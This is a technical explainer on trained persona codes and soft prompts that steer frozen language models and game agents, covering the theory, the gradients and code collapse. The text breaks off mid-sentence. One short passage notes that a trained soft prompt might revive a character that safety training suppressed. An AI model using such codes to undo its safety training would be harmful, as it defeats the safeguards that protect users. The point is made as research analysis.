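# Learned persona embeddings as soft prompts: how trained vectors steer an agent's behaviour without written instructions

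## What a learned character code is

A learned character code is a list of numbers that an agent receives alongside its ordinary input. Training adjusts the numbers until they make the agent behave as one particular character. For example, an agent playing a text adventure game might receive the same room description twice, each time with a different code. It steals when given the first code and fights when given the second, though neither code contains the word "thief" or "adventurer". *Thespian* (Cui, Peng and Riedl, 2023) presents an agent with a code for each of those two characters, though it also has a separate set of output scores for each. Thief and adventurer are personas, meaning stable profiles of behaviour. Other personas include "highly agreeable" and one real person's way of answering questions.

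### Vectors, policies and training

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that represents something a neural network processes, such as a word, a room or a person. Training sets the numbers, and items that call for similar treatment usually end up with similar vectors.

A policy is the part of an agent that turns an observation into an action. In most game agents, the network computes a score for every available action. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, which the program uses to pick an action at random. If "steal" scores 2 and "attack" scores 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. An ordinary policy is written $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$. Adding a character code $z$ makes it $\pi(a \mid o, z)$. The observation changes at every step, but $z$ stays the same for as long as the agent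 plays that character.

A language model fits the same description, with text as the observation and the next piece of text as the action. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a vector, in a table, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes a sequence of $n$ vectors. From this sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the model receives vectors rather than letters, it can run the same computation on vectors that don't come from the table.

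Gradient descent sets the numbers. A loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one, for instance by how improbable the model made the correct next word. For each adjustable number $z$, the gradient of the loss gives the direction that increases the loss, and gradient descent moves $z$ a small step the other way: $z \leftarrow z - \eta\, \partial L / \partial z$, where $\eta$ is the step size. It repeats this on new examples, often thousands of times. The adjustable numbers inside a network are its weights. Training can change some weights (the trainable ones) and leave others fixed (the frozen ones). In a frozen model, all the weights are fixed. A gradient can still pass backwards through a frozen model to the input, so a character code can be trained without retraining the model.

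### The soft prompt and its alternatives

A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors that sit in a model's input where word embeddings would normally go, but match no word in the vocabulary. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) gives the standard form. The text becomes a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, one per token, and the soft prompt is a matrix $P$ with $p$ rows of the same width. The frozen model receives the two stacked, $[P; X]$, and training updates only $P$ to raise the probability of the correct output. For the paper's largest model, which has 11 billion weights, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers.

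In the thief-and-adventurer agent, the code is a single vector. Cui and colleagues concatenate it with the embedding of the observation, which makes one longer vector instead of a longer sequence. They call the code a soft prompt by analogy with the work of Lester and colleagues.

A written instruction such as "You are a thief" needs no training, anyone can read it, and it carries over to other models, but each of its vectors has to be a row of the embedding table. Soft prompts don't have that constraint, and the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) lists this as one of two differences between them and prompts made of words. Some soft prompt can therefore do whatever a written instruction of the same length can do, since it can use the same vectors, but gradient descent may not find a good one.

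A developer can train a whole model for each character, but this is resource-intensive. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, a paper on computer-controlled game characters, Hong (2026) points out that the memory and training required grow in proportion to the number of characters, and that every new character needs its own full training run.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids storing a full copy of the model for each adapted version. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of the weight matrices, so that a layer that computed $W_0x$ now computes $W_0x + BAx$. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix $W_0$ holds about 151 million numbers, while the thin matrices $A$ and $B$ at rank 2 hold 49,152 between them. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, need about 354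 gigabytes of storage, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

So LoRA can also give each character a small file, but it changes the function the model computes, while a soft prompt changes only the input to that function. Hu and colleagues saw drawbacks in training the input because the extra vectors use up part of a limited input length and, in their experience, are hard to optimise.

A steering vector is instead added to the network's activations, the intermediate vectors it produces at every layer. The common methods don't use gradient descent. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes one called Activation Addition, in which a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference back in while the model generates text. Later methods average the difference over many examples.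 *PERSONA* (2026) applies the idea to personality by adding and combining vectors for different traits.

Prompting and steering overlap. A prompt also works by changing activations, and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token, whereas the simplest steering vectors apply the same push at every token. Some researchers also find steering vectors by optimisation instead of subtraction, as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) acknowledges. The remaining difference is that a soft prompt acts from the input, while a steering vector acts inside the network.

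### Free codes and encoded codes

Character codes come about in two ways, and the choice matters a good deal for what an experiment can show.

A free code is a vector that gradient descent adjusts directly, one per persona. It starts as random numbers, and everything it ends up containing came from the training signal. The thief's code is free in this sense. So are the codes in *Personality Latents* (2026), which fits a vector to one person's own writing by passing gradients through a language model. That work also shares each person's vector across several language models, and for this it needs adapters: small trained networks that each turn a character code into soft-prompt vectors for one given model. (Other papers use "adapter" for LoRA corrections too, which are a different thing.)

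An encoded code is the output of a network that takes in data about the persona. The data are often scores on the Big Five, the five broad dimensions by which many psychologists describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Each is a continuous scale, so a person can be slightly or extremely extraverted. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) represents a persona as five numbers between 0 and 100 and trains a two-layer network to turn them into 64 soft-prompt vectors for a frozen model. Hong starts from a written description of two or three sentences. A frozen language model converts the description into 1,024 numbers, and a small trained layer reduces those to the 64 numbers that the game agent receives.

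A free code must be trained for each new persona, using records or rewards for that persona. An encoder produces a code for a new persona immediately, even if the profile wasn't in its training data, though the agent may not behave as the profile describes. An encoded code is also limited to the information in the encoder's input. Five trait scores can't convey that someone grew up in Jakarta, but a free code fitted to that person's conversations might.

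Several recent designs combine soft prompts with encoders. In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026), all users share one soft prompt, and an encoder computes a set of multipliers for each user, one per vector in the prompt. *CoPersona* (2026) projects an encoded persona vector into soft-prompt vectors but trains the language model at the same time, so some of what it learns about users may be stored in the model's weights.

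### Where the idea came from

The problem of inconsistent character first appeared in conversation models. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) shows a model, trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation, that gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England when asked a series of similar questions. Its answers blended the replies of the many people in its training data. The paper's remedy was to give each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, called a speaker embedding, which entered the network at every step of composing a reply. Training adjusted these vectors together with the word embeddings and all the other weights. Nobody labelled the users by age or country, but users who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors. If one British-sounding user had said where they lived, the model could use that answer for a user with a similar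 vector who had never been asked.

The persona model improved on the ordinary model, but only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 47.2 to 42.2. Excluding ties, human judges found the persona model's answers more consistent in 56.7% of cases. Most of those preferences were slight, with the persona model rated clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases and the ordinary model in 1.6%. The persona model could still give inconsistent answers, as when one simulated user said it lived in Indonesia and came from England. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes the first follow-ups, including an extension that could produce replies for a persona without learning from any of that persona's conversations.

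Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of examples, produced a similar device. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) describes DIAYN, a method for training simulated robots to learn varied skills without a task. DIAYN draws a code $z$ at random at the start of each episode and joins it to the agent's observation. A second network, the discriminator, estimates which code is active from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward is $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $q$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the true code and $p$ is the probability of drawing that code. With six equally likely codes, the reward is 0 if the discriminator gives all six equal probability, and $\log 6$, about 1.79, if it is certain and correct. Some codes came to produce running, others hopping or flips, though the reward did not specify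 any of these movements.

DIAYN's codes are fixed labels rather than learned ones, and training shapes the policy around them. The method contributed a training signal that rewards the agent when its behaviour reveals which code it was given. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that a slight difference in the states visited is enough to make two skills distinguishable, so they also reward randomness in the agent's actions, which pushes the skills further apart. Hong raises another problem for personas, which is that a game designer cannot request an agreeable character by picking a DIAYN code, because nobody knows what a code does until they have watched the behaviour it produces. Hong's agent keeps the identifiability signal but takes its codes from written descriptions.

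In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) froze a language model and trained only a short sequence of "virtual tokens" placed before its input, with separate trainable values at every layer. Training about 250,000 numbers was enough to match full retraining at turning tables of data into sentences. They also proposed training one prefix per user, so that a service could add or remove a user by adding or deleting a prefix, and could process many users' requests together on one shared model.

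Li and Liang also tried training vectors at the input layer only, which is a soft prompt in the strict sense, and this did much worse. Its best score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written reference text, was 62.2, against 69.7 for the full prefix. Yet prompt tuning, which Lester and colleagues published later that year, also trains vectors only at the input layer, and it worked well. Model size probably explains the difference. Li and Liang's result comes from a model with 345 million weights. Lester and colleagues tested a range of sizes and found that soft prompts lagged behind full retraining on small models but caught up at 11 billion weights, where even a single vector gave strong results. The tasks also differed. Lester and colleagues used mostly language-understanding questions with short answers, while playing a character in conversation seems closer to the open-ended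 writing on which the input-only version did poorly.

In *Selective Prompting Tuning for Personalized Conversations with LLMs*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained four soft prompts for persona dialogue on a frozen model, plus a retriever that picks one to suit the conversation so far. Judges scored replies for agreement with the persona from 0 to 2, and the average rose from 1.33 with a single soft prompt to 1.89 with the set of four. But the persona was still written into the input as four or five sentences, and none of the soft prompts stood for a persona. Instead, one came to dominate the opening turns of a conversation and tended to produce emojis, while another took over later and produced few.

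Later work has mostly moved towards codes for individual users. For example, *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) stores a user's history as a small matrix and computes a soft prompt from it for each new input, so the prompt the frozen model receives depends on the topic as well as the person.

### What the evidence has to answer

An agent can act in character for reasons other than its code. Huang and colleagues include the written persona in the input, and Cui and colleagues give each character its own output scores. The cleanest test of whether the code causes the behaviour is to swap only the code and hold everything else fixed. If the agent behaves the same whatever code it receives, the system shows what researchers call collapse.

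A code may change behaviour without letting an observer tell which persona is which. Separation is how reliably an observer can distinguish behaviour under different codes. A common measure is persona identification accuracy, the share of cases in which a classifier names the right persona from a record of behaviour. The accuracy means little without the chance level, which is 50% for two equally common personas and about 0.33% for 300. A classifier can also score highly by detecting a trivial habit, as the loophole in DIAYN's reward shows, so it also matters whether people perceive the difference and whether it is the intended one.

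A model could do well on the characters used in training by memorising each one. Experimenters can check for this with a held-out persona, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. With an encoder, they compute a code from the new persona's data and see whether the resulting behaviour fits. With a free code, they must first fit the code to some of the persona's records, then test whether it predicts what the persona does in situations outside those records.

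## Theory: how a vector added to the input changes what the agent does

### A code as a bias

The simplest way to give an agent a character code is to join it to the observation and pass the longer vector through a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$. Some columns of $W$ multiply the observation $o$ and the rest multiply the code $z$, so the output splits into two parts:

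$$W\begin{bmatrix} o \\ z \end{bmatrix} = W_o\,o + W_z\,z$$

The second part, $W_z z$, doesn't depend on the observation, so it stays constant as long as the agent plays one character. The layer adds this constant vector, usually called a bias, to its output at every step. *Feature-wise transformations*, an article on networks that take in side information, explains that joining a code to the input of a linear layer is equivalent to adding a bias that depends on the code. The thief-and-adventurer agent of Cui and colleagues begins with a layer of this kind.

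Suppose the layer outputs action scores directly, and the agent can only steal or fight. Without any code, stealing scores 1.0 and fighting scores 1.2 in a room with a guard and a purse. In a second room with a guard but no purse, stealing scores −2.0. The thief code adds 1.5 to the stealing score and subtracts 0.5 from the fighting score. The adventurer code subtracts 0.5 from the stealing score and adds 1.0 to the fighting score.

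| Code | Scores with a purse (steal, fight) | Probability of stealing | Scores without a purse | Probability of stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 1.2 | 0.45 | −2.0, 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Thief | 2.5, 0.7 | 0.86 | −0.5, 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Adventurer | 0.5, 2.2 | 0.15 | −2.5, 2.2 | 0.01 |

The thief code shifts the gap between the two scores by 2.0 in both rooms, which multiplies the odds of stealing by $e^2$, about 7.4. In the first room, the agent behaves like a convincing thief. In the second, it tries to steal a purse that isn't there on 23% of its turns. A larger shift makes these attempts more frequent, and a smaller one makes the agent leave real purses alone. So with a single linear layer, a character can only be a fixed preference for some actions over others.

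For the thief to steal only where there is something to steal, the network needs a nonlinear step after the code enters. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden unit could compute $\max(0,\ v + c - 1)$, where $v$ is 1 if the room contains a purse and 0 if not, and $c$ is the code's contribution, 1 for the thief and 0 for the adventurer. The unit outputs 1 for a thief in a room with a purse and 0 in the three other cases. If the next layer adds twice that output to the stealing score, the thief's score rises by 2 in a room with a purse and stays the same in a room without one.

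The code is still a bias here, but it now moves the threshold of a unit that also depends on the room. Training the code and the network together can create such units, but if the network is frozen, the code can only use units that already exist.

### Scaling as well as shifting

Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, lets the code multiply as well as add:

$$h'_\ell = \gamma_\ell(z) \odot h_\ell + \beta_\ell(z)$$

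Here $h_\ell$ is the output of hidden layer $\ell$, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and small networks compute the scales $\gamma_\ell$ and shifts $\beta_\ell$ from the code. If every scale is 1, the shifts act as a plain bias. *Visual Reasoning with Multi-hop Feature Modulation* (2018) uses FiLM to answer questions about images, and notes that two numbers per feature are enough to amplify it, switch it off or reverse its sign.

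With FiLM, the selective thief no longer needs a carefully placed threshold. Suppose a unit that feeds the stealing score outputs 1 when there is a purse and 0 otherwise. A scale of 3 makes the thief respond strongly to purses, and a scale of 0 makes the adventurer ignore them. Neither scale has any effect in a room without a purse. Because the scales are constant for a given character, multiplying a unit's output by $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying all the unit's outgoing weights by $\gamma$, so each character in effect gets its own rescaled copy of the network.

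Hong applies FiLM at all three hidden layers of a game agent. The layers have 256, 256 and 128 units, so one code sets 640 scales and 640 shifts. Across characters, these 1,280 numbers can vary along at most 16 independent directions, because Hong's encoder reduces each written description to 16 numbers before expanding it into the 64-number code, and the networks that produce the scales and shifts are linear. Appending the code to the input can imitate FiLM if enough nonlinear layers follow, and Hong found it competitive.

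### Attention, and what happens as the text gets longer

A soft prompt's vectors instead occupy their own positions in a language model's input. They affect the text only through attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). For the current position, an attention head computes a score for every position it can draw on. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of one "value" vector from each position.

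Soft-prompt vectors enter the same average as the content, meaning the ordinary tokens of the text. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the exponentiated scores over the content and $S_p$ the same sum over the prompt. Grouping the terms gives

$$\text{output} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{(attention over the content)} + \lambda\,\text{(attention over the prompt)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{S_p}{S_p + S_c}$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derives this form for prefix-tuning, which trains separate vectors at every layer. *HyperPELT* (2022) describes $\lambda$ as the sum of the attention weights on the prefix. The formula also covers soft prompts placed at the front of the input in models that process text from left to right. Later text cannot change the activations these vectors produce at any layer, so the activations act as a fixed prefix.

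If an attention head has one prompt vector that scores 2 and ten content tokens that each score 0, the prompt's share of the output is $\lambda = e^2/(e^2+10) \approx 0.42$. With 1,000 content tokens, $\lambda$ falls almost sixtyfold, to 0.007. A code joined to the observation doesn't have this problem, because $W_z z$ is as large at step 1,000 as at step 1.

A persona need not fade sixtyfold over a long conversation. Scores enter through an exponential, so raising the prompt's score from 2 to 6.6 brings $\lambda$ back to 0.42. Using more vectors also helps: 64 of them, each scoring 2, would get 0.32 of the weight against 1,000 tokens. Extra tokens lower $\lambda$ only to the extent that they draw weight themselves. If 990 of the 1,000 score −10, they draw almost none, and $\lambda$ is again 0.42.

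The conclusion is weaker still for a model with many layers, because the prompt changes the activations of the early tokens and later tokens draw on those. The agent's own replies also stay in the text, and after fifty replies in a thief's voice, the next is likely to be in that voice too. On the other hand, training only on short conversations doesn't push the prompt's attention scores to be as high as long ones require. The formula correctly describes how the prompt and the other tokens share attention weight, but I don't think anyone could use it to calculate how soon a deep model will stop playing its character.

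A prompt can also be too strong. If a thousand prompt vectors each score 2 and ten content tokens each score 0, the prompt gets 99.9% of the attention weight, leaving 0.1% for the question. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for prompts made of words. If the prompt is much longer than the task, then with high probability the model gives the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. A much shorter prompt usually makes little difference. The paper recommends a prompt length proportional to the length of the answers. For trained prefixes, Li and Liang found that performance rose with length up to 200 vectors on summarisation and 10 on turning tables into sentences, then fell slightly.

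### What a prefix cannot change

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses the same formula to argue that prefixes have a structural limit. A prefix multiplies the weight of every content token by the same factor, $1-\lambda$. Suppose a head gives "salad" a weight of 0.6 and "plate" 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.42, the weights become 0.35 and 0.17, so "salad" still gets twice as much as "plate". No prefix can reverse that order within the layer, but retraining the head's matrices can.

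The prefix also adds a vector to the head's output. If the prefix is a single vector, the added vector always points in the same direction, and the content affects only its size. With ten prefix vectors, the added vector could in principle be any combination of ten directions. But in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the weights within the prefix barely changed from one input to another, so the direction of the added vector barely changed either. A soft prompt therefore acts on an attention head roughly as a joined code acts on a linear layer, except that its strength depends on the text.

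In tests of the theory on small transformers, a model with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences right. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on that task. Training a one-vector prefix for it instead gave 0%, because the head still attended most to the smallest digits first. A second model, with one layer and four heads, was trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so without a prefix the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

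The second result seems the better analogy for personas. A pretrained language model has seen text by both rude and polite people, and a question alone doesn't determine which kind of person should answer. A fixed shift in the model's activations can determine this if the model already computes both answers. Petrov and colleagues found signs of this in the activations, which didn't group by task without a prefix but formed a separate cluster for each prefix.

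Prefixes could also combine skills. With a trained ten-vector prefix, a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could sort upwards and then add 1 with 93% accuracy, though its original training had never combined the two. A prefix for counting how often each digit occurs reached only 1%. A lack of trainable numbers doesn't explain that failure, because in a four-layer model a LoRA correction learned to count with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with as many trainable numbers scored 0%.

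The limit is looser in deep networks than in a single layer. Suppose the first layer's prefix adds a vector $\mu$ to every position, so that position $i$ carries $(1-\alpha_i)t_i + \alpha_i\mu$, where $t_i$ is its ordinary output and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that it gave the prefix. Ignoring the layers in between, the next head's score for positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + \alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu$$

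where $H$ is the frozen matrix that compares positions. The third term matters most for personas. Apart from its scale factor, it depends only on token $j$, so a thief code can raise the score of every word for something valuable, provided $H$ already links the direction $\mu$ to such words. Only the first term compares the two tokens with each other, and the prefix can do nothing to it except shrink it. A code can therefore change what a deep model concentrates on, but it can't teach the model a new relation between pairs of words.

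Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems and that large pretrained models may behave differently. Their proof also may not cover a soft prompt placed after the text, because its activations in deeper layers then depend on that text.

### Universality results

Other theorems seem to contradict this. A prompting method is universal if, for any function in some broad class and any error tolerance, some prompt brings the model's output within that tolerance of the function's. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that soft prompts are universal for sequence-to-sequence functions, but identifies cases where they fail on a given frozen transformer. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

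*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), from the researchers who identified the limit, shows that one attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function of a single input vector. The prefix serves as a lookup table in which each vector holds an example input and the desired output for it. The head averages these outputs, giving most weight to the examples closest to the actual input. This is consistent with the earlier limit because, with only one content vector, there is no relative attention between content vectors to change.

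The proof covers inputs on a sphere of dimension $m \geq 8$, and its bound on prefix length grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. At $m = 8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about $10^{114}$. A tighter bound may exist, but the proof also needs specially built weights, which, according to the paper, are unlikely to arise from training on real data. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a review, raises a related objection to proofs by construction, that training may be unable to find a suitable prefix even if one exists.

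Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for special weights. They take a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights and calculate a soft prompt that makes it approximate any reasonably smooth function of a single input vector. The prompt again acts as a table of examples, and attention averages the ones near the input. The number of prompt vectors needed depends on $d$, the number of independent ways in which the input varies. For the smoothest functions they treat, the error with $n$ prompt vectors shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, so at $d = 10$, halving the error takes 64 times as many vectors.

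This is good evidence that the range of behaviours soft prompts can produce doesn't depend on special weights. It's weaker evidence about personas in conversation, where the input is a long text and a table of situations and responses would be a poor way to store a character. A game agent that compresses its observation into one vector is closer to the theorem's setting.

In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) study how many input–output pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise when the transformer is arbitrary, not chosen for convenience. The number grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length divided by the length of a pair. The model's weights and the maximum size of its input vectors also set a ceiling that a longer prompt cannot raise. They calculate that one earlier universality construction would need a prompt of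 more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorise two short pairs.

Petrov and colleagues' limit is on which functions of the content a prefix can bring about, and it still allows a single soft-prompt vector to produce a very large number of distinguishable outputs. When they gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, each of its 32,000 vocabulary tokens as a one-token prompt, they got 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting one free vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively.

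### Personas the model has never met

A frozen model can play a new character if the character's behaviour lies within what the model can already do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) formalises this claim. Pretraining data come from many sources, so a model that predicts them well must infer the source from the text so far. An ideal model would do this by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. A prompt then works as artificial evidence about the source. If the target is a single source that had some probability in pretraining, a long enough prompt can make the ideal model predict it as well as possible.

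They tested this by training small networks on coins of every bias, then using soft prompts to adapt them to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six soft-prompt vectors made the networks' predictions optimal, but no sequence of six ordinary tokens did. They then tried a mixture in which each sequence was equally likely to come from a 20% coin or an 80% coin. Soft prompts improved prediction but fell short of the optimum, and 25 vectors did no better than six. Retraining all the weights reached the optimum, as did LoRA on the transformer.

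The first case is encouraging for personas, because a person with an unusual combination of traits, say very extraverted and rather disagreeable, probably lies between people whose writing the model has seen, much as an untested bias lies between tested ones. The mixture case suggests, less obviously, that a soft prompt would be poor at representing "someone in this household", where each conversation comes from one family member and the model has to infer which one, even if the model could imitate every member separately.

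Genewein and colleagues also expect failure when the target needs behaviour unlike anything in pretraining, though they admit that it's hard to know what meets that description for the largest models. A character who speaks a language absent from the training data is a fairly clear case. Petrov and colleagues predict that even many example translations in the prompt would not be enough. But using the name of someone's sister takes no new skill, and a code could store a fact like that, subject to the memory limit. A code may therefore be able to make the model portray a private individual who is absent from its training data.

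A trained code could bring back a character that safety training has suppressed, if the model still has it. Petrov and colleagues take the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that current alignment methods hide unwanted skills without removing them.

When a game agent's network trains together with its character codes, the weights can change to suit each character. Once the developer freezes the network, a code fitted for a new character is largely limited to behaviour the network has already learned. If rewards have only taught an agent to steal and fight, a new code might produce a cautious thief or a greedy adventurer, but it is unlikely to produce a competent healer.

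*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes measuring how far a behaviour lies from what a model already does by counting the soft-prompt vectors needed to produce it. In a model with 410 million weights, one vector cut the loss on repeating a single token from 19.8 to 0.158, and four brought it almost to zero. Repeating a nine-token string took 64 vectors to bring the loss equally close to zero. The same count could rank personas by how far they lie from a given model's existing behaviour. However, a high count can also mean that gradient descent failed to find a shorter prompt that exists.

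## Theory: how training gives each code its character

### The gradient on a code

A free code acquires a character through gradient descent, which moves the code whenever its persona is in training. The direction of the move depends on which actions are rewarded for that persona or appear in its records.

The direction follows from the layer that joins the code to the observation. That layer computes $h = W_o\,o + W_z\,z$, so raising the $j$-th number of the code by a small amount raises the $i$-th output by $(W_z)_{ij}$ times that amount. Adding up the effect on the loss through every output gives

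$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i (W_z)_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = W_z^\top\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}.$$

The later layers determine how $h$ must change to lower the loss, and $W_z^\top$ converts that into a change in the code. The same chain rule applies in a frozen language model, which has many more layers between the code and the loss.

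The agent receives the same code at every step of a game, so the code's gradient for the whole game is the sum of the gradients from each step. Gradients from different rooms cancel out when they point in opposite directions. The code therefore accumulates the behaviour that the persona shows across many situations, which is close to what people mean by character.

In a constructed example of one training step, the agent is in the room with a guard and a purse, where stealing scores 1.0, fighting scores 1.2 and the agent steals with probability 0.45. A thief code and an adventurer code both start at (0, 0), and $W_z$ is the identity matrix, so the two numbers in a code are added directly to the two scores. A simple policy-gradient method uses the loss $-R \log \pi(a \mid o, z)$, where $R$ is the reward that followed action $a$. With softmax and a reward of 1, the negative gradient is $1 -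 \pi(a)$ for the score of the chosen action and $-\pi(b)$ for the score of any other action $b$.

In the thief's game, the agent steals and earns a reward of 1. The push is (0.55, −0.55), and with a step size of 0.1 the thief code moves to (0.055, −0.055), which raises the probability of stealing under that code to 0.48. In the adventurer's game, the agent fights and earns a reward of 1, so the push is (−0.45, 0.45). The adventurer code moves to (−0.045, 0.045), and the probability of stealing under it falls to 0.43. Each further rewarded theft moves the thief code in the same direction, but by slightly less. After about 35 of them, the agent steals with probability 0.86.

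If fighting earns the thief nothing, then $R = 0$ and the code doesn't move, so the thief code stays at zero until the agent happens to steal. Cui and colleagues use an actor-critic method, which subtracts a predicted reward from the actual one, so an action that earns less than predicted pushes the code in the opposite direction. Training on a person's records doesn't depend on the agent happening to choose a rewarded action, because each recorded action or word produces the same push as a reward of 1 for choosing it.

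If both characters had been rewarded for stealing, both codes would have moved to (0.055, −0.055). Random starting values would make the numbers differ without giving the characters different preferences. Two personas whose rewards or records hardly differ will behave almost alike, even if their codes look very different.

Training updates a code only during games played with its own persona. In a thief game, for example, the computation doesn't use the adventurer code, so that code's gradient is zero, while the shared weights change in every game. Cui and colleagues therefore switch the character, the reward function and the code together every two games.

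With thousands of personas, training rarely updates each code. *Personality Latents* samples 16 people per training step for 30,000 steps, so with roughly 9,500 people in training, each code gets about 50 updates if the sampling is even. To compensate, it uses a step size of 0.01 for the codes, about 33 times the one for the shared networks. The method follows *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (Bojanowski, Joulin and colleagues, 2017), which gave every image in a dataset its own free vector and trained the vectors together with a network that turns them into images. Its step size for the vectors was ten times the one for the network.

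### Collapse

A network can still learn to ignore its codes. Suppose most of the people in a dataset write polite, conventional replies. A model that writes such replies whatever code it receives already has a low loss for nearly everyone, so using the code can reduce the loss only a little. *Personality Latents* describes the degenerate solution for soft prompts, in which the adapter turns every code into the same generic prefix.

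Collapse also tends to persist, because the gradient reaches the codes through $W_z^\top$. Once $W_z$ is close to zero, the codes barely change unless training first changes the shared weights.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied collapse in an earlier method, Variational Preference Learning. The method's encoder turns a user's choices between pairs of chatbot responses into a code, and its decoder uses the code to score new responses. In collapse, the decoder ignores the code. Kim and Kim trace this to two causes. Human choices are noisy and hard to compress into a code, so the decoder learns early in training to ignore it. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict what a typical user would choose. The method's loss adds to the problem by penalising codes for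 departing from a standard bell curve. The penalty disappears when every user's code follows that same curve, but the code then carries no information about the user.

Kim and Kim detect collapse by measuring active units, the share of the code's dimensions that vary noticeably from one user to another. They used a dataset with four types of simulated user, who valued helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The older method had 0% active units at every setting they tried. With a three-billion-weight language model, it predicted 57.03% of choices correctly, while a model with no user codes predicted 57.07%.

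Active codes can also be nearly useless. On a version with two types of user, the older method had 88% active units at its best setting but predicted 62.37% of choices correctly, compared with 62.25% without codes. Counting active units can therefore reveal a collapse, but a high count doesn't mean the codes improve predictions.

Kim and Kim suspect that powerful decoders are especially likely to ignore codes. On a simple dataset about favourite pets, the older method's accuracy was 99.67% with a three-billion-weight model and 75.33% with an eight-billion-weight model. But at one setting on the two-type dataset, the larger model kept 91% of units active, compared with 14% for the smaller one, so size alone doesn't predict which model will collapse.

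The change can be abrupt. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a 32-number code for a person's values from survey answers, then converts it into a steering vector or a soft prompt for a frozen language model. Xu and colleagues trained 15 versions of the encoder while choosing its settings. Nine finished with a loss of 0.051 or less, and the other six with a loss between 0.48 and 0.52, which Xu and colleagues attribute to collapse.

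Kim and Kim's remedy is to invent an opposite for every user by reversing all of that user's choices. The encoder produces an average code $\mu$ for the real user and $\mu_{\text{swap}}$ for the invented one, and an extra loss term pushes the two apart:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the term is 1 if the encoder gives both users the same code and 0 if it gives them opposite codes. With this term and two changes to the architecture, accuracy on the four-type dataset rose to 61.56%, and 82% of units were active. Xu and colleagues apply the same method to survey answers. The method needs data that can be reversed, such as yes-or-no answers. It's unclear what the reverse of a blog post would be.

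### The margin loss

For free text, *Personality Latents* compares codes directly. A person's own code should explain their writing better than somebody else's code does, by at least a margin $m$:

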